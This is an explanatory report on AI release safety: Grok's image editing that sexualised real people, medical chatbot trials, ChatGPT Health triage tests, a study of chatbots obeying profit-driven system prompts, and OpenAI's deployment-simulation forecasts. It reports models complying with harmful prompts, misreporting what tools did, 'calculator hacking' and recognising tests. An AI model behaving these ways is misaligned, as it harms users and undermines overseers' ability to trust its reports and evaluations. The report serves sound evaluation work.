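The Decoder attributes the figure of 1.8 million images of women to the New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had previously sued over its research. The other two estimates come from the Center alone. 444.hu's *Mától tilos a meztelenítő AI-appok használata* (2026) notes that the Center based its estimate of 3 million sexualised images on a sample. The Center classified about 65% of the sampled images as sexualised, which implies a total of about 4.6 million images.

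The group examined 20,000 images, so each one represents about 230. Its estimate for children is based on roughly 100 images in the sample. Chance could easily have made that 80 or 120, which would put the estimate between about 18,000 and 28,000. Vergnolle writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but 23,000 is a central estimate, and the group judged whether a person looked like a child, not whether each picture broke the law. The estimate covers only 11 days, so the total for the whole episode could be higher.

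The 3 million figure needs similar care. It includes pictures of people in swimwear or underwear, presumably including Musk's own bikini picture, as well as more explicit ones, and it doesn't show who consented. But even if only a tenth of the images showed real people who had not agreed, that would be 300,000 images in 11 days.

On 8 January X began limiting image generation in Grok's public replies to paying subscribers. Fewer people could then use the feature, and X had payment details for those who could, but a subscriber could still use it to undress a stranger in a photograph. In mid-January X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing photographs to put real people in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. It also said it would block users from generating such images in countries where they are illegal. That block depends on where the user is, so it does little for a victim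 whose photograph is edited by someone in a country where the images are legal.

The UK's communications regulator, Ofcom, confirmed that X had introduced measures against intimate images, according to Mondaq's *Ofcom's Investigations Into AI Platforms* (2026). But Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content*.

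Grok produced about 270,000 sexualised images a day on average, according to the campaign group's estimate. If X had switched the button off on 2 January, two days after the surge began, it might have prevented more than a million of these images.

### Why xAI could have expected this

Grok did what users asked for in plain words, so nobody had to discover a hidden flaw in the model. Websites that undress people in photographs had existed for years, and Ghosh and colleagues discuss them as an established form of abuse that chatbots made easier. According to 444.hu, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue mapped 181 such sites and found that together they averaged more than 40 million unique visitors a month from December 2025 to March 2026. The European Parliament had called for action against undressing apps in November 2025, a month before xAI added the button.

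Other companies already had a basic safeguard. OpenAI and Google block requests to show a person naked or in a sexual act, although people can get round the blocks, as Koever (2026) points out in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*. Requests involving swimwear are harder to police because people have innocent reasons to edit holiday photographs. But X knew which account had posted each picture, so it could have let people edit only their own photographs at first. That would have made it much harder to digitally undress a stranger in a public reply.

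Safety staff might have proposed something like this before launch if there had been enough of them. According to internal documents described by the Washington Post and cited by Vergnolle, the team responsible for preventing major harms from Grok had two or three people for most of 2025. She contrasts this with an estimated 83.5 million monthly users. The size of the team is more worrying than the ratio, because one good filter can protect every user, but two or three people would struggle to review changes to instructions, test new features and follow up reports of abuse all at once.

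Vergnolle argues that Grok's safeguards were "removed, or never built" for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. She also cites lawsuits that accuse xAI of failing to implement "industry-standard guardrails" and of training a model on child sexual abuse material. According to Gamereactor's *Ofcom escalates Grok probe*, X has maintained that it removes illegal content, suspends offending accounts and cooperates with the authorities, and that anyone who makes illegal images with Grok will face consequences. X's response covers how it deals with users who break the law, but doesn't explain why Grok fulfilled their requests.

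The speed of release is a weaker explanation if xAI wanted an edgy product. A delay would have given the company time to block Grok from undressing people in images, but it would have changed little if xAI saw loose limits as an attraction. xAI had already promoted a "spicy" mode for Grok's image and video generator, so it had at least decided to permit more sexual content than its main competitors did.

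### The regulators' investigations

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January, demanded an explanation by 9 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). Under the UK's Online Safety Act, a platform must update its risk assessment before making any significant change to its service. This rule suits cases like Grok's because it applies to a new button as well as a new model. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

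The Act covers Grok on X because users share its images with one another. According to Mondaq, it does not cover a chatbot that interacts only with its own user, searches no more than one website or database, and cannot produce pornography.

By October 2026 Ofcom had gathered its evidence but had not issued a provisional finding. It said it would now decide whether X had met its duties, and that X could then respond to any provisional findings. The investigation's one practical result so far is that X changed its systems after Ofcom discovered that accounts without age verification could sometimes see pornography on the site.

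In January 2026 the European Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of the year, according to The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*. Later that month it opened a case under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026) reports that the Commission is examining whether X assessed the risks of Grok's features and sent the Commission a report before deploying them. The Commission had fined X €120 million in December 2025 for misleading verification badges and other breaches unrelated to Grok's images.

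Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a system related to it, so X should have assessed it. Her argument is persuasive for the Grok account, which X's users reach without leaving the site. On 3 December 2026, more than ten months after the Commission's investigation began, she described it as unresolved.

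Other authorities moved faster. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January. California's attorney general opened an investigation the same month and demanded in a letter that xAI stop producing the images. These actions could pressure xAI while people were still using the feature, whereas a fine imposed a year later can only discourage the next release.

### The EU's ban

A European Union ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of people without their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026. Outrage over Grok helped prompt the ban, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover.

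The ban can also apply to general chatbots, not just apps built for undressing people. According to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), a general chatbot is covered if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Those safeguards must reliably prevent the images and correct any misuse that people observe or report. Companies therefore have a legal reason to test for this misuse before launch and to hold the product back if it fails.

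The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) lists possible safeguards, such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering images and limiting use. Testers might break the law by checking whether a model produces child abuse images, so the regulation recognises legitimate red teaming as a possible exception where national law allows it.

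Many of the Grok images would still be legal under the ban on intimate images of adults. The ban covers realistic depictions of exposed intimate parts or sexually explicit activity, and excludes partly nude pictures that show neither. A company could therefore comply with it and still let users put a stranger in a bikini. UA.News mentions a fake picture of Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister, in a bikini among those that caused the outrage, but the ban probably wouldn't cover it. Lawmakers limited the ban because a wider one could also catch tools for trying on clothes.

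Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another rule when it had not yet enforced its existing ones. The Digital Services Act already required X to assess the risk, and faster enforcement might have done more for Grok's victims than a ban that began 11 months later. But the ban does fill a gap, because it applies to makers of image generators even when no large social network is involved.

Enforcement has started unevenly. On the first day, nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible, according to a German think tank cited by UA.News. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed the national regulators the law requires. The law should be easier to enforce against xAI than against an anonymous website, because xAI is a known company and regulators can test its product.

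## Medical advice: good test scores and poor results with the public

Bad medical advice is harder to spot than the problem with Grok's pictures, because people ask for advice when they don't know the answer. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 300 million people bring health questions to ChatGPT each week. Language models score almost perfectly on medical licensing exams, but an exam question contains all the facts needed to answer it, while a worried person's message often leaves some out.

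### The Oxford trial

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues tested whether chatbots help ordinary people decide what to do about a medical problem. The team, led from the University of Oxford, recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024. Three doctors had written ten scenarios about common conditions, such as gallstones and pneumonia. Participants imagined they were the patient and chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. They also named the conditions that had influenced their choice. Four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions for each scenario.

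The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each used a different chatbot, based on OpenAI's GPT‑4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, which can search the web. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group gave 600 answers.

Bean and colleagues also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The table compares the models' performance alone with how often they named a relevant condition when a participant asked the questions.

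| Model | Chose the right level of care, alone | Named a relevant condition, alone | Named a relevant condition in conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT‑4o | 64.7% | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 48.8% | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 55.5% | 90.8% | 73.2% |

The participants did much worse than the models alone. Those who used a chatbot named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. If chatbot users named a relevant condition in a third of cases, the control group would have done so in about 47%.

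The scoring may explain part of the gap between models and people. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, which favours long answers, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. But the researchers scored the control group the same way, so the scoring doesn't explain why people with a chatbot did worse than people without one.

### Where the conversations broke down

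The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information needed to identify the condition. One participant given the gallstones scenario didn't mention where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. In 7 of the 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the chatbot asked.

The chatbots also made mistakes. Two participants described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which in their scenario came from bleeding around the brain. GPT‑4o told the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. Only the second had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, but a doctor would have asked the first about that.

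Even when a chatbot named a relevant condition, participants often left it out of their answers. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these suggestions were correct. Participants had to choose between them without medical training, and 38.7% of the conditions they listed were correct. A more knowledgeable model would make fewer wrong suggestions, but patients could still fail to mention the right symptom.

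### What the usual tests missed

Bean and colleagues then checked whether standard tests could have predicted these results. They tested each model on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions, and compared its scores with its users' results. The models usually passed, but their scores had little relation to how well their users did. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20% in the trial.

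The researchers had GPT‑4o play the patient in 300 conversations, which seems more realistic than a test without conversation. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right care 57.3% of the time, better than real users did. Their scores were also a poor guide to which scenarios real users would find difficult. In scenarios where simulated patients scored 10 percentage points higher on choosing care, real users scored only 2 or 3 points higher. The two groups' scores for naming conditions were unrelated.

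Spending more time on either kind of test would therefore not have revealed the problem. A company could have spent a year adding exam questions and become more confident in a chatbot that did not help its users. A trial with real people did reveal the problem, and its data collection took just under eight weeks. The researchers paid each participant £2.25, or about £2,900 in total, though staff and computing would have cost more. OpenAI could easily afford such a trial before a major launch, but the trial would not fit into a one-week testing schedule.

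The trial has limits. The participants were not ill, so they did not feel the fear that might make a real patient describe symptoms more carefully or less carefully. The models are also old. Bean and colleagues released the first version of the paper in April 2025, and *Nature Medicine* published it in February 2026, when OpenAI was retiring GPT‑4o from ChatGPT.

Members of the team answered this objection in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself*, saying that studies of newer models suggest the same problems remain. The evidence is mixed. *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* tested 16 ChatGPT models on 45 cases and found no overall improvement with newer models. The best model, o1-mini, got 78% of cases right.

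*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested later models on respiratory questions, and they did better. ChatGPT‑5.5 recommended an acceptable level of care 88.7% of the time, Gemini 3.5 Flash 82.0% and Grok 4.1 75.3%. In high-risk cases, ChatGPT recommended care that was not urgent enough 8% of the time, Gemini 16% and Grok 22%. But both studies tested models without real users, so they can't show whether the gap Bean and colleagues found has closed.

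### ChatGPT Health

On 7 January 2026, OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, a separate space inside ChatGPT where users could connect their medical records and fitness apps. *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) stated that the feature was "not intended for diagnosis or treatment".

OpenAI had prepared for this launch more thoroughly than for most of its products. Over two years, more than 260 doctors had given feedback on its models' answers more than 600,000 times. OpenAI also tested the model on HealthBench, which scores answers to realistic health conversations. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the benchmark includes more than 48,000 scoring criteria written by doctors. It is a better test than an exam because an answer can lose marks for being unclear or for failing to send someone to a doctor. But it does not measure what a patient understands or does after reading the answer.

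OpenAI also used a staged rollout. It opened a waitlist, admitted a small group of users and planned to include everyone "in the coming weeks". The wider launch came more than six months later, on 23 July, and only for adults in the United States. OpenAI said doctors had tested the product extensively before that, but its announcement gave no error rates.

More than 70% of early users' health conversations took place in ordinary ChatGPT, outside the separate space. OpenAI responded by letting users draw on their connected records anywhere in ChatGPT. The finding also shows that a cautious rollout of a health product can achieve little when a general chatbot already answers the same questions, since people on the waitlist could still ask ChatGPT about symptoms such as chest pain.

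### A disputed test of emergencies

The first independent test of ChatGPT Health appeared in February 2026. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested its triage, meaning its decisions about how urgently a patient needs care. They wrote 60 cases and varied details such as the patient's race and sex, producing 960 answers. ChatGPT Health had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to an emergency department immediately.

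ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than needed in 33 of 64 answers about emergencies, or 52%. That figure received wide coverage, but it comes from only four cases about two conditions. A severe asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 errors, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood of people who lack insulin, accounted for the other five. The researchers also tested four textbook emergencies, including stroke and severe allergic reaction, and ChatGPT Health advised going to an emergency department in all 128 answers. It recommended unnecessary care in 65% of answers about minor problems.

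OpenAI told Pulse, a magazine for British family doctors, that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to this objection. The researchers gave the same cases to six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and changed how the question was worded and how the model had to answer. The table shows how often the models recommended less than emergency care in the four emergency cases.

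| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies rated too low |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters, with an explanation | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter only | 21% |

The 50% is less alarming than it looks, because all of those answers told the patient to get seen soon, usually the same day. Many added that the patient should go to an emergency department if, for example, a blood sugar reading was high. The scoring counted this conditional advice as "within 24 to 48 hours". A doctor who reviewed a sample of answers also disagreed that the asthma patient clearly needed an emergency department.

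So the 52% figure is a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies. But Fraile Navarro and colleagues have not shown that ChatGPT Health is safe. They did not test the product itself, and they acknowledge that changing the format may have changed the models' advice as well as its score.

The two teams also disagree about how using real patients would change the results. Ramaswamy and colleagues expect worse results, because patients leave out information. Fraile Navarro and colleagues point out that a chatbot can ask for missing information, which the original test did not allow. The Oxford transcripts give some support to both views, but more to the first, because fewer than half of the participants who began with too little information added any later.

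Ramaswamy and colleagues also report a result that is harder to blame on the scoring. ChatGPT Health can display a banner with a crisis line number. The banner appeared in all 16 answers when a 27-year-old patient said he had thought about taking a lot of pills, but in none when the researchers added normal laboratory results to the same message. Only 4 of the 14 versions of the suicide-related cases ever triggered the banner, and it appeared more reliably for a patient who had not thought of a method than for patients who had.

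OpenAI's staff could have found this fault in a day by adding irrelevant details to messages that should trigger the banner and checking whether it still appeared. They would not have needed to interpret the chatbot's answers. OpenAI had particular reason to check, since families were already suing it over deaths by suicide.

Making a chatbot more cautious solves only part of the problem. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), GPT‑4o and GPT‑5 both recognised all 28 emergencies, but they chose the right level of care in only 42% and 46% of all cases, and their errors tended to overstate the urgency. A chatbot that sent every patient to hospital would also catch every emergency, but it would fill the hospitals, and users might stop believing its warnings.

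### Sam Nelson and the medical lawsuits

Sam Nelson died in May 2025, aged 19, after combining alcohol, the prescription drug Xanax and kratom, a herbal product with opioid-like effects. On 12 May 2026 his parents, Leila Turner-Scott and Angus Scott, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman over his death. They say ChatGPT encouraged him to take Xanax for nausea from the kratom, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court claiming chatbot gave advice* (2026).

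The suit alleges that ChatGPT at first refused to advise Nelson on drug use and warned him of the risks. After OpenAI launched GPT‑4o in 2024, the chatbot allegedly began to discuss doses and interactions in the authoritative language of a doctor. His parents also say it told him how to get illegal drugs and used its memory of his drug use to personalise its suggestions. Like other families suing OpenAI, they accuse the company of skipping safety tests to keep up with Google.

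Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, said the conversations took place on a version of ChatGPT that is no longer available, and that ChatGPT is not a substitute for medical care. As in the earlier suits, he pointed to the company's current safeguards.

If ChatGPT changed as the suit alleges, OpenAI could have discovered it without a long delay. Staff can collect questions that the current model refuses, ask the new model the same questions, and read the answers that differ. Some differences would be improvements. Someone who is going to take drugs anyway may be safer if the model clearly warns that two of them are dangerous together than if it refuses to answer. But a reviewer could easily have distinguished such a warning from advice on what to take next.

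The parents also asked the court to pause the rollout of ChatGPT Health. Their son had used ordinary ChatGPT and died months before OpenAI announced the new product, so a pause would not address what they say happened to him.

In another case, reported in Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT gave him dangerous medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance. He says he delayed treatment until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Pulmonary embolism was one of the ten Oxford scenarios, so such a trial can cover the kind of mistake he alleges. Neither suit has established that ChatGPT caused the injury, and both face the unsettled question of whether a chatbot is legally a product.

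### When a seller writes the instructions

Businesses also build their own chatbots on these models and write the system prompts. A company selling food supplements may instruct its chatbot to recommend the expensive ones. In *The Missing Red Line*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested how eight models behaved when such instructions conflicted with a customer's safety.

Petrova and Burden wrote 32 scenarios, seven of them about health, in which the products with the highest profit margins were also the most likely to hurt the customer. They ran each scenario at five levels of commercial pressure, ranging from no sales goal to instructions that revenue was all that mattered, which included the line "Do not include caveats that create purchase hesitation." One model played the customer, and another, Claude Opus 4.5, scored each conversation from 1 (protected the customer) to 10 (fully obeyed the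 harmful instructions). They counted a score of 7 or more as a catastrophic failure. The table gives the failure rates at the highest pressure.

| Model | Health scenarios | All scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT‑5.2 | 0% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 24% | 32% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37% | 29% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 39% | 27% |
| Mistral Large | 40% | 26% |
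| Grok 4.1 | 54% | 41% |

Grok told a customer on blood thinners that a supplement had "no known interactions" and discouraged them from asking a doctor. Gemini told a diabetic that a high-sugar supplement was "perfectly safe for your condition". In a few conversations, the model wrote in its reasoning that it should refuse and then went ahead with the sale, so such failures were not always ordinary hallucinations.

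The title refers to the finding that no model became more careful as the possible harm grew from minor to critical. Five of the eight scored worse in the more dangerous scenarios. But those scenarios also involved different products and customers, so severity may not have been the cause.

The instructions at the highest pressure level are extreme, and Petrova and Burden did not measure how many businesses write similar ones. Milder instructions sometimes had the same effect. When Grok was told only to highlight premium products where appropriate, it helped an influencer promote a supplement as a "natural insulin alternative" to people with type 1 diabetes, who die without insulin.

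The customers were simulated, and the Oxford trial gives reason to doubt that simulated people behave like real ones. That matters less here, because a false statement about blood thinners is dangerous whoever asks. Claude Opus 4.5 graded the test and also came first on it, which is a more obvious concern. The researchers checked this by having GPT‑5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro score 450 related conversations, and both also rated Claude models higher than the others. Human reviewers' scores for 100 conversations agreed closely with Claude's. Seven health scenarios are still too few to rank models that scored within a few points of each other.

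A model's developer can test for this kind of conflict, though it can't test every system prompt that businesses will write after launch. The results for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT‑5.2 show that a model can resist nearly all of these instructions. A business needs to repeat such a test whenever it changes its prompt.

### Evidence that chatbots help patients

Many people turn to a chatbot because they can't easily see a doctor. Girish Nadkarni, the senior author of the critical study of ChatGPT Health, told Healthcare Brew (2026) that "the need for these tools is real". *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* reviews research in which users value asking questions at any time and getting explanations fitted to their situation, and report that chatbots help them understand their symptoms.

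OpenAI has evidence that ChatGPT's health answers themselves have become good. For its *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), doctors wrote replies to typical health questions, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of doctors reviewed 3,500 replies, some written by the doctors and some by OpenAI's models. The panel rated GPT‑5.5 Instant's replies higher than the doctors' and found that the model missed fewer warning signs. OpenAI also reported that the share of health answers flagged for a possible factual error had fallen by 71% in two months, but it did not give the share that remained. It designed and ran both measurements itself.

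People with some medical training can gain a great deal from using a language model. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those who used one found the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, against 32.4% for the rest. The students worked on different cases from the Oxford participants, so the results aren't directly comparable. But medical students are more likely to know which symptoms matter and which suggestions to believe, which is where the Oxford conversations failed.

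None of this shows that patients who use chatbots end up healthier. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of the research, found that the evidence on symptom checking came mainly from people's reports of their own use and opinions. Studies of whether people would follow a chatbot's advice mostly recorded their intentions rather than their actions.

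The waitlist for ChatGPT Health gave OpenAI an unusual chance to run a randomized trial. It could have admitted people at random and, with their consent, asked everyone who had joined the list a few months later whether they had sought care and whether they had needed it. Those still waiting would have been the control group. OpenAI could have done this without delaying the July launch.

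## Predicting harms before release: an experiment on GPT-5 models

A trial with about 1,300 people, like the Oxford one, can reveal a problem that affects half of them. It will almost certainly miss a fault that occurs in one conversation in 100,000. If a fault occurs in a fraction *p* of conversations and a company tests *n* conversations chosen at random, the chance that the fault appears at least once is

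1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a fault occurs in a fraction *p* of conversations, it takes about 3/*p* conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The table compares a one-in-100,000 fault with a more common one and a much rarer one, assuming each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users has one conversation a week.

| How common the fault is | Chance of appearing in 10,000 tests | Chance of appearing in 300,000 tests | Cases in a week, all users | Cases in a week, rollout to 1% |
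|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 1.2 million | 12,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 95% | 12,000 | 120 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1% | 3% | 120 | about 1 |

The company also has to notice the fault, and one strange reply among 300,000 is easy to overlook. Estimating how common the fault is takes even more conversations, because a sample expected to contain three cases will contain none about 5% of the time and six or more about 8% of the time.

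Testers can find a rare fault in far fewer conversations if they know which topic triggers it. Suppose a fault occurs once in 10 million conversations, and only in those about mixing medicines, which are one in 1,000. It then occurs once in every 10,000 conversations on that topic, so testing 30,000 of them gives a 95% chance of finding it.

OpenAI's regular tests take this approach, using difficult messages that earlier models handled badly. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on these "challenging prompts" do not represent ordinary use. The tests can show that a model fails on difficult messages, but not how many users will encounter those failures.

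### Replaying old conversations with a new model

In June 2026, OpenAI announced a way to forecast how often a new model will misbehave by having it answer messages that people sent to the previous model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) calls this method deployment simulation.

Software removes identifying information from earlier conversations and picks a random sample of users' messages. For each message, it keeps the conversation up to and including that message and discards the old model's reply and everything after it. The new model then writes a reply. If someone had asked GPT‑5.2 five questions about a lease and the software picked the third, GPT‑5.4 would receive the first two questions, GPT‑5.2's answers to them, and the third question.

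An automated audit then searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour not yet on OpenAI's list. Staff add any important ones, write a grading instruction for each kind, and freeze the instructions so that nobody can adjust them to suit the outcome. Another model, GPT‑5 Thinking, uses these instructions to label the replies, and the share it labels as misbehaviour is the forecast. If OpenAI launches the model, staff apply the same instructions to its real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

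Williams and colleagues at OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations were with the "Thinking" versions of GPT‑5, GPT‑5.1, GPT‑5.2 and GPT‑5.4, which write out their reasoning before they answer. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern forbidden content, such as harassment or help with self-harm, and the other nine mostly concern deception, such as inventing facts. Sycophancy is not a category of its own, although two categories cover reinforcing delusions and encouraging emotional dependence. A replay of this kind might have exposed the GPT‑4o update's flattery, but only if someone had set up the grader or the audit to look for it.

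The forecasts for GPT‑5.1 and GPT‑5.2 were retrospective. For GPT‑5.4, the team publicly registered predictions in March 2026, before the launch. It then improved the simulation and registered new predictions in April, six weeks after the launch. No one on the team had looked at the real results by then, so the new predictions could not have been fitted to them.

### Hits and misses

Before a launch, a company mainly wants to know whether a problem will get better or worse. Williams and colleagues compared how well the simulation and the challenging prompts predicted this in the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right in 12 cases (92%), and the challenging prompts in 7 (54%).

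Thirteen cases is a small sample, and three of them concern extremist content. No model produced extremist content in the challenging-prompt test, so that test predicted no change and was counted as wrong in all three. Without those cases, the simulation would be right in 9 out of 10 and the challenging-prompt test in 7 out of 10, a smaller advantage than the percentages suggest.

The simulation also forecasts the rate itself. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the launches. For a true rate of 10 in 100,000, an error of that size would give a forecast of about 7 or 15. Williams and colleagues describe the forecasts as generally within two to five times the real rate. The table gives some of the April forecasts for GPT‑5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

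| Behaviour | GPT‑5.2, measured | GPT‑5.4, forecast | GPT‑5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Misstating what a tool did or found | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first two forecasts were very accurate. The simulation correctly predicted that GPT‑5.4 would misstate the results of its tools about three times as often as GPT‑5.2, a warning that a company could act on before launch.

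The largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues' forecast for GPT‑5.4 was 21 times too low. However, they found that their audit would have caught the behaviour before the launch of GPT‑5.1, the model in which it first appeared.

The threefold miss on emotional reliance is more worrying, because such reliance is closer to what families allege in the suicide lawsuits. The forecast was a slight fall from GPT‑5.2's rate, but the measured rate was two and a half times GPT‑5.2's. A company that trusted this forecast would have worried less about a problem that was growing.

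The simulation also did no better overall than assuming that each behaviour would stay as common as it had been with GPT‑5.2. Williams and colleagues scored both methods with a penalty like the one used in pre-training. A forecast of *p* receives a penalty of −log *p* for each real reply that shows the fault and −log(1 − *p*) for each reply that doesn't. The simulation had a lower penalty in 11 of 20 categories, but its average penalty was slightly higher.

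This scoring gives the most weight to common faults, and the simulation would have come out ahead if invented facts had been excluded. It had also appeared slightly ahead until the researchers found that they had registered GPT‑5.2's rate of invented facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 268. They corrected the error even though doing so made their own method look worse.

Assuming no change is hard to beat when most rates hardly change. The simulation was more accurate than that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9. But a company cannot know before launch which rates will change. OpenAI acknowledges that the simulation occasionally makes large errors, so when it predicts a large increase, it is hard to tell whether the warning is real or the method is at fault.

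To find the source of the errors, the researchers replayed GPT‑5.4's own conversations with GPT‑5.4. The model and the users' messages were the same as in real use, so any difference had to come from the simulation. These differences caused most of the largest errors, and without them the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the software generating the replayed replies differed from the software that serves the public, and they say they have since fixed this. Forecasts registered before a launch and not changed afterward would be a convincing test of the fix.

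Even a good forecast may not stay accurate after release. In a typical category, rates varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. Changes to the system prompt may explain part of this variation, so a company that edits the prompt after launch would need to run the replay again.

### Models that recognise tests

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it does with the public. To see how easily GPT‑5.2 could do this, Williams and colleagues gave it transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. For every kind of conventional test, it labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts as tests. These transcripts often contained obvious signs of testing, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py".

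GPT‑5.2 also labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, often because users were trying out the chatbot or asking for help with schoolwork. It labelled 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, so it could barely tell replays from real use, which is what testers want.

The researchers also searched the model's written reasoning for references to being tested. The reasoning mentioned evaluation in 1.2% and 26.8% of cases in two groups of tests designed to provoke misbehavior, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. More broadly, it discussed how someone might check or judge the model's work in more than 60% of those tests and 0.12% of real conversations. The rates in replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real ones.

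These counts depend on the model writing down what influences it. A later model might recognise a test without mentioning it, and the monitor would miss this. A more direct check would be to compare the model's replies to the same request in a test format and in an ordinary conversation, because this doesn't rely on the model's written reasoning.

### Limits of a replay

A company launching its first chatbot has no earlier conversations to replay. Old conversations are also a poor guide to a new feature. Before xAI gave Grok a button for editing other people's photographs, its records would have contained few of the requests that later caused the harm. Williams and colleagues warn that their results do not show the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do.

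The new model writes only one reply in each replay, so even when the sample includes a long conversation, the old model wrote all the earlier replies. If a new model flatters someone a little in each answer and builds on its own flattery, the replay will show only the first step. OpenAI says preliminary experiments with several turns did not meaningfully improve its estimates. That may be true on average but not for the few people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

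OpenAI has a separate test for long conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. A program simulates a difficult user and adapts to what the chatbot says, and the test counts a violation in any reply, not just the last. The GPT‑5.4 system card reports that the model did better than its predecessors in all the mental health evaluations of this kind. But Williams and colleagues found that after launch the model encouraged emotional reliance at a much higher rate in ordinary use. Both results can be right, because a model may get worse with typical users even if it improves with very difficult ones.

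The conversations come only from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files. People may be more likely to use a temporary chat to describe a crime or suicidal thoughts, so the sample may understate some of the most serious problems.

Chatbots that use tools are harder to replay, because an untested model could send a real email or delete a real file. In a separate experiment with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, another model imitated the tools' responses. At first, a model asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the imitation only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the same as guessing, when the imitating model also received the original session, a copy of the code and examples of past responses.

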